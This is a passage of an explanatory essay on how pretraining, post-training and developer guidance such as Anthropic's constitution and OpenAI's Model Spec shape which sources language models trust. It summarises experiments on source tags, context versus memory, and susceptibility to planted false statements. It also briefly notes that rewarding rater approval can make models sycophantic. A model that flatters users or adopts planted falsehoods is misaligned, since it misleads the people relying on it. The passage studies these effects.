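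A defender of the behavioural view can answer that a good test must include situations where the pretender and the believer would act differently, as the letter to Home Depot does. If no such situation exists, the difference has no practical consequences. But researchers can only try a limited number of situations, and a model trained to pass those may behave differently in one they didn't try. That is one reason to look inside the model too, though the available readouts are hard to interpret.

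A developer can often avoid the word "believes" and report something more informative, such as whether the model used a claim in an unrelated task, named the article it came from, or revised its answer when a better source disagreed. A model may have one of these abilities without the others.

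## How training and developers' guidance shape what models trust

Models pick up habits such as believing a civil registry over a random username in training, first by learning to predict text and then in post-training. Programmers don't write these habits as rules. Developers also publish guidance on how far they want their models to trust documents, and they use some of it in training.

### From predicting text to weighing sources

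In training, a model incurs a penalty for each piece of text it fails to expect:

loss = −ln P(the text that actually comes next)

This penalty takes no account of truth or sources, but it could still lead a model to treat sources differently. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran an experiment on this idea. The underlying argument has five steps:

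1. A model lowers its loss by using whatever helps it predict text.
2. The same facts turn up in many texts, so learning a fact from one text helps to predict others.
3. Some kinds of text agree with the rest more often. A Wikipedia article, for example, is probably more useful for predicting other text than a post on the anonymous forum 4chan.
4. Texts carry signs of what kind they are, such as layout, tone or a publisher's name.
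5. A model therefore predicts better if it relies more on text with the signs of a reliable kind.

Suppose half the statements a model reads come from an encyclopedia and half from a forum, and other texts agree with 95% of the encyclopedia's statements and 60% of the forum's. If the model ignores the source, its best prediction is a 77.5% chance of agreement for every statement, which gives an average loss of about 0.53. If it distinguishes the sources, it can predict 95% for the encyclopedia and 60% for the forum, which lowers the average loss to about 0.44.

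Learning to predict text favors sources that agree with other text, even when that text is false. If thousands of pages repeat a myth, a page that repeats it helps a model predict the others better than a page that corrects it. And even where weighing sources would improve prediction, training may not find a way to do it. Within one document the reward for using earlier information is direct, because a model that copies a name from the first paragraph predicts the fifth better. Across documents it is much less direct, because absorbing one text may help only when the model reads another one later.

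### Reliable and unreliable tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the evidence about a source lies in separate documents. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with meaningless aliases. In a definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" was a tag that stood for the source, and "xyz" was the alias for Cleopatra. Each tag was a random string, so the model, Pythia 2.8B, had no earlier reason to trust one over another.

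In the first stage of training, the model read definitions of aliases, each marked with one of two tags, and separately read questions and answers about those aliases. When a definition had the first tag, the answers always matched it, so if "xyz" was defined as a particular queen, the answers also described "xyz" as a queen. When a definition had the second tag, the answers never matched it. For example, a definition might equate "abc" with Socrates while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. In the second stage, the model read only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag.

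When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers more often matched definitions that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The second stage did not reward this difference, because the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well.

The effect disappeared when the tags carried no information about reliability and grew as they became more informative. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source. It relied on the source's reputation even where the answers it had read supported the opposite conclusion.

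The researchers found the same effect in other language models, including Llama 2 7B, and in a small image model. In the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. However, when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of the effect. They have no explanation for this, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages.

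Learning a definition with the reliable tag may also help the model answer questions about the same alias because, after the first stage, both push the model's weights in more similar directions. The researchers measured this similarity before the model had trained on either the definition or the questions, but they don't know why it arose. They also considered whether the model looks up a definition's tag when it answers. This is unlikely because, in the standard setup, their probes couldn't recover the tag from the model's activations.

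All this concerns what a model stores in its weights. When the researchers put the definitions before the questions, as in a prompt, the model used them but the effect didn't appear. The experiment may therefore help explain why a model remembers more from Wikipedia than from 4chan, but it doesn't explain why Schuster and colleagues' models preferred a government agency's table in the context. A model might well use the same signs of reliability in both situations, but that is a guess.

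### Repetition, errors and rare facts

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied how a model learns to use its context. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, changing one property of the documents at a time. Then they gave it texts about new people and texts that contradicted what it had learned. (This is a different team from Kim, Kim and Thorne, who varied the quality of evidence.)

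| Training documents | Answers correctly from a text about a new person | When a text contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| State each fact once | Never learns to | Follows memory |
| State each fact twice | Learns to | Follows the text, even when sure of its memory |
| State each fact twice, with 1% errors | 31.5% by the end of training | Follows the text at first, memory later |
| The same, but with some people far more common than others | 84.0% by the end of training | Follows memory for common people, the text for rare ones |

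Repetition matters because a model can predict the first mention of a fact only from memory, but can copy the second from the first. If copying always works, training does not favor memory over copying. Errors in 1% of first mentions limit the accuracy of copying, and the model switches to memory once memory is more accurate.

After the switch, a model that remembers almost everything rarely needs the supplied text during training, so it becomes worse at using texts about people who weren't in its training data. People who appear rarely in the data keep the model using the text, because it never learns them well enough to do without it. In the uneven version, a person's frequency was proportional to 1 ÷ rank, so the most common person appeared 100 times as often as the hundredth. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had earlier used the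 same kind of skew to train one model to use both memory and supplied information on a classification task.

When the data were uneven but had no errors, the model mostly followed the text, however confident it was in its memory. With too many errors, it was bad at using information from the text, even when the data were uneven. At an error rate of 10%, it answered 57.4% of questions about new people correctly.

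An event after the training cutoff is like one of these rare people, because the model has no strong memory to contradict the text. In training, following the text in such cases was almost always right. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1 adopted so many false answers about recent events in Lai and Huang's test, though results from an eight-layer model may not carry over to GPT-5.1. The errors in the eight-layer model's training text were also spread randomly across kinds of paragraph, so the model could learn how often texts are wrong in general but not which texts to doubt. Repeating the study with some kinds of paragraph reliable and others unreliable would connect it with the study on tags.

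Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in real models whose developers have released versions from different points in training. Pythia learned to use its context before it could recall facts well, and at first it followed the context when context and memory disagreed. Later it favoured its memory, and the larger Pythia models did so most strongly. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody varied Pythia's training data to see what caused the change. If the explanation is right, removing every duplicate and inconsistency from the training data could make a model worse at choosing between context and memory. The length of the training text may matter too. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that more informative context during training shifts a model from storing information to looking it up in the context.

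### What post-training changes

Post-training can reward a model for staying faithful to a document, which should make it follow supplied text more. It can also reward the model for rejecting a question's false premise, which should make it follow supplied text less. Rewarding answers that human raters like could make the model agree with users, especially on claims that neither the model nor the rater can check.

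The best way to learn how training affects what a model trusts is to compare the same model before and after training. Kim and colleagues did this with two models and Tulu, a public set of instruction-following examples. The table shows whether the models followed a text or their memory when the two contradicted each other.

| Model | Memory: before | Memory: after | Text: before | Text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
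| Pythia 6.9B | 86.8% | 18.3% | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 55.1% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 71.6% |

Post-training reversed the preference in both. Kim and colleagues suggest that such examples teach models to stick to the text they are given. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the examples differ from ordinary web text in many other ways.

Post-training changed other models differently. Li and colleagues measured how much a correct statement from a document or a user multiplied the odds of a right answer. These are their figures for two models before and after post-training, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in Qwen3-8B.

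| Model and questions | Document: before | Document: after | User: before | User: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, common sense | 10.6 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 53.3 | 6.0 | 42.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, common sense | 10.5 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 12.3 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 15.6 |

After post-training, Llama became less dependent on outside statements and Qwen became more dependent. Results also differed in EoBench, where post-training made most models less likely to follow a false statement but made Qwen3-8B more likely to. Post-training seems to have no single effect on trust. Its effect depends on the developer's examples and rewards, which are often secret.

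Li and colleagues found a shift in relative weight from users towards documents in both families. They suggest that post-training may favour authoritative sources, but they didn't test this. The shift is some evidence against the idea that post-training mainly teaches models to defer to users, although a model can become more sycophantic in tone or opinion without giving a user's factual claims more weight.

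The effect of rewarding models for pleasing raters is harder to isolate. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but the two versions may differ in more than their rewards. The three commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's test followed a lone false sentence almost every time, yet they were also the best at ignoring it when told to use their own knowledge. He thinks the same instruction training may explain both results, but he also couldn't isolate its effect because he had no earlier versions of these models to compare.

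The clearest causal evidence on how training affects resistance to false claims comes from Kim and colleagues' small model. They briefly trained it further on text about 1,000 people, varying only the error rate. If the model had never seen errors before, training with them led it to trust its memory when it was confident, and more errors strengthened this effect. If it had already learned from text with errors, further training without them made it rely less on its memory. They propose that developers could include more errors when training assistants that search the open web, and fewer for those that read curated legal or medical databases.

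Like a prompt that favours memory, this would help mainly where the model has relevant knowledge from training. It could also make the model reject more correct information, since Qwen3-8B accepted fewer correct statements after Li and colleagues trained it to resist wrong ones.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training to describe the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The document distinguishes the parties whose instructions count (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) from "conversational inputs", such as documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude should use judgement about the content of these inputs and treat any instructions in them as information. The same applies to results that one copy of Claude sends to another.

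Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains little about how to judge a factual claim, and this is partly deliberate. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, because rules can't cover every case and because it thinks a narrow rule can affect a model's wider behaviour in unwanted ways. It does let a business change Claude's default, for example by instructing Claude to trust what users say about their occupation even though Claude can't check it.

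The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, has a rule that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs are "assumed to contain untrusted data" and that any instructions in them are only information. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the 2025 version ranks untrusted text below every other level of authority. These rules cover which instructions a model should follow and don't address whether the supplied text is accurate.

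System prompts are more specific. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company's published instructions for that model, includes the notice mentioned earlier about two suspended Claude models. The notice supports a claim that Claude can't check on its own with dates, the reason (US export controls) and a link to a statement. It tells Claude to confirm the events, not deny them, and to search for newer information if it can, because the notice may be outdated.

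Elsewhere, the prompt tells Claude not to rely on memory. If someone asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child, Claude should find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't, it shouldn't give a dose from memory. Because an eating disorder helpline that Claude might remember has closed, the prompt gives a different one. The prompt also tells Claude to be cautious about text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic, since the user could have written it.

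### Guidance against behaviour

In tests, models' behaviour only partly matches this guidance. Anthropic wants its models to be sceptical of unreliable websites, but in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, a site's reliability had almost no relation to how far models changed their answers. The test used older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result may not apply to current ones.

Jeripity Venkata points out that because the commercial models readily follow a single sentence, they are easy to correct but also easy to mislead with fluent falsehoods. Following the sentence doesn't clearly breach the guidance, though, because it named no source that a model could recognise as unreliable, and someone who types a statement just before a question may well want the model to use it.

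Models may adopt supplied text partly for reasons that have little to do with trust. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models stopped giving answers they knew in more than 60% of cases, across six models, when an unrelated passage came first. If the mere presence of text can stop a model from giving an answer it knows, a high rate of adoption doesn't show that the model judged the text to be reliable.

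Models covered by the same guidance can behave very differently. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but in Shapira and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 followed sources described as reliable far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did. Half of the suggestions were correct, so neither model's behaviour is clearly what "good judgement" requires. OpenAI tests its models against individual clauses of the Model Spec, using short conversations and a written standard for each. This works well for an instruction such as "answer only in haiku", but to test trust in a document, someone would first have to decide what the right response is.

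### Three aims

Developers and researchers disagree about what a model should aim to do with supplied text. It could aim to be faithful to the text, to give the true answer, or to report who made a claim and how doubtful the claim is.

The best argument for faithfulness to supplied documents is that people can check it. A lawyer who asks what a contract says can compare the answer with the contract. If the model silently "corrects" a clause from memory, the lawyer may never notice, and the memory may be wrong or out of date. Faithfulness also makes responsibility clear, because whoever chose the documents answers for their quality. A hospital that has already checked its drug database doesn't want a model to overrule it. But no one is responsible for vetting the results of an open web search, so a perfectly faithful model would repeat bad advice it found there, such as putting glue on pizza.

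Defenders of accuracy can reply that most people ask questions to get the right answer, not to learn what some page contains. A wrong dose can harm a patient even if the model copied it correctly. Wu and colleagues express this aim when they ask whether a model can ignore wrong documents and still let right ones correct it. Accuracy doesn't always favour memory, as Anthropic's rule about children's medicine shows. But accuracy is a poor guide to handling a single claim the model can't check, because a developer who punishes the model for every plausible falsehood it adopts may only teach it to reject true articles too.

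A model that openly attributes a claim to its source gives the user the information it has. An answer such as "CBS News reported in November that Richard McPhail would take over; I haven't found a second source" is useful whether or not the report is right, because the user can check it. Attribution also lets the model use a claim without presenting it as its own knowledge.

The stated doubt has to vary with the evidence, or it becomes a disclaimer that people learn to skip. A developer could encourage this with a standard penalty:

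penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose 90 of 100 articles are right and the model can't tell which. Stating 90% each time gives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%. The average penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence matches the share of articles that are right.

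Attributing claims to their sources also has limits. A model that fills in a form or sends a payment must act on one version of the facts, and a caveat in its notes doesn't help if nobody reads them. The model could still ask for confirmation before taking an action with serious consequences.

Whether a model should aim for faithfulness to the supplied text, accuracy or attribution depends partly on the task. A summary should keep an author's mistakes, but an answer to a medical question should not repeat them. When a model can't check a claim, these aims conflict less than they seem to. Faithfulness and accuracy both usually favour using a plausible report when there is nothing better, and the model can name the source in a few words.
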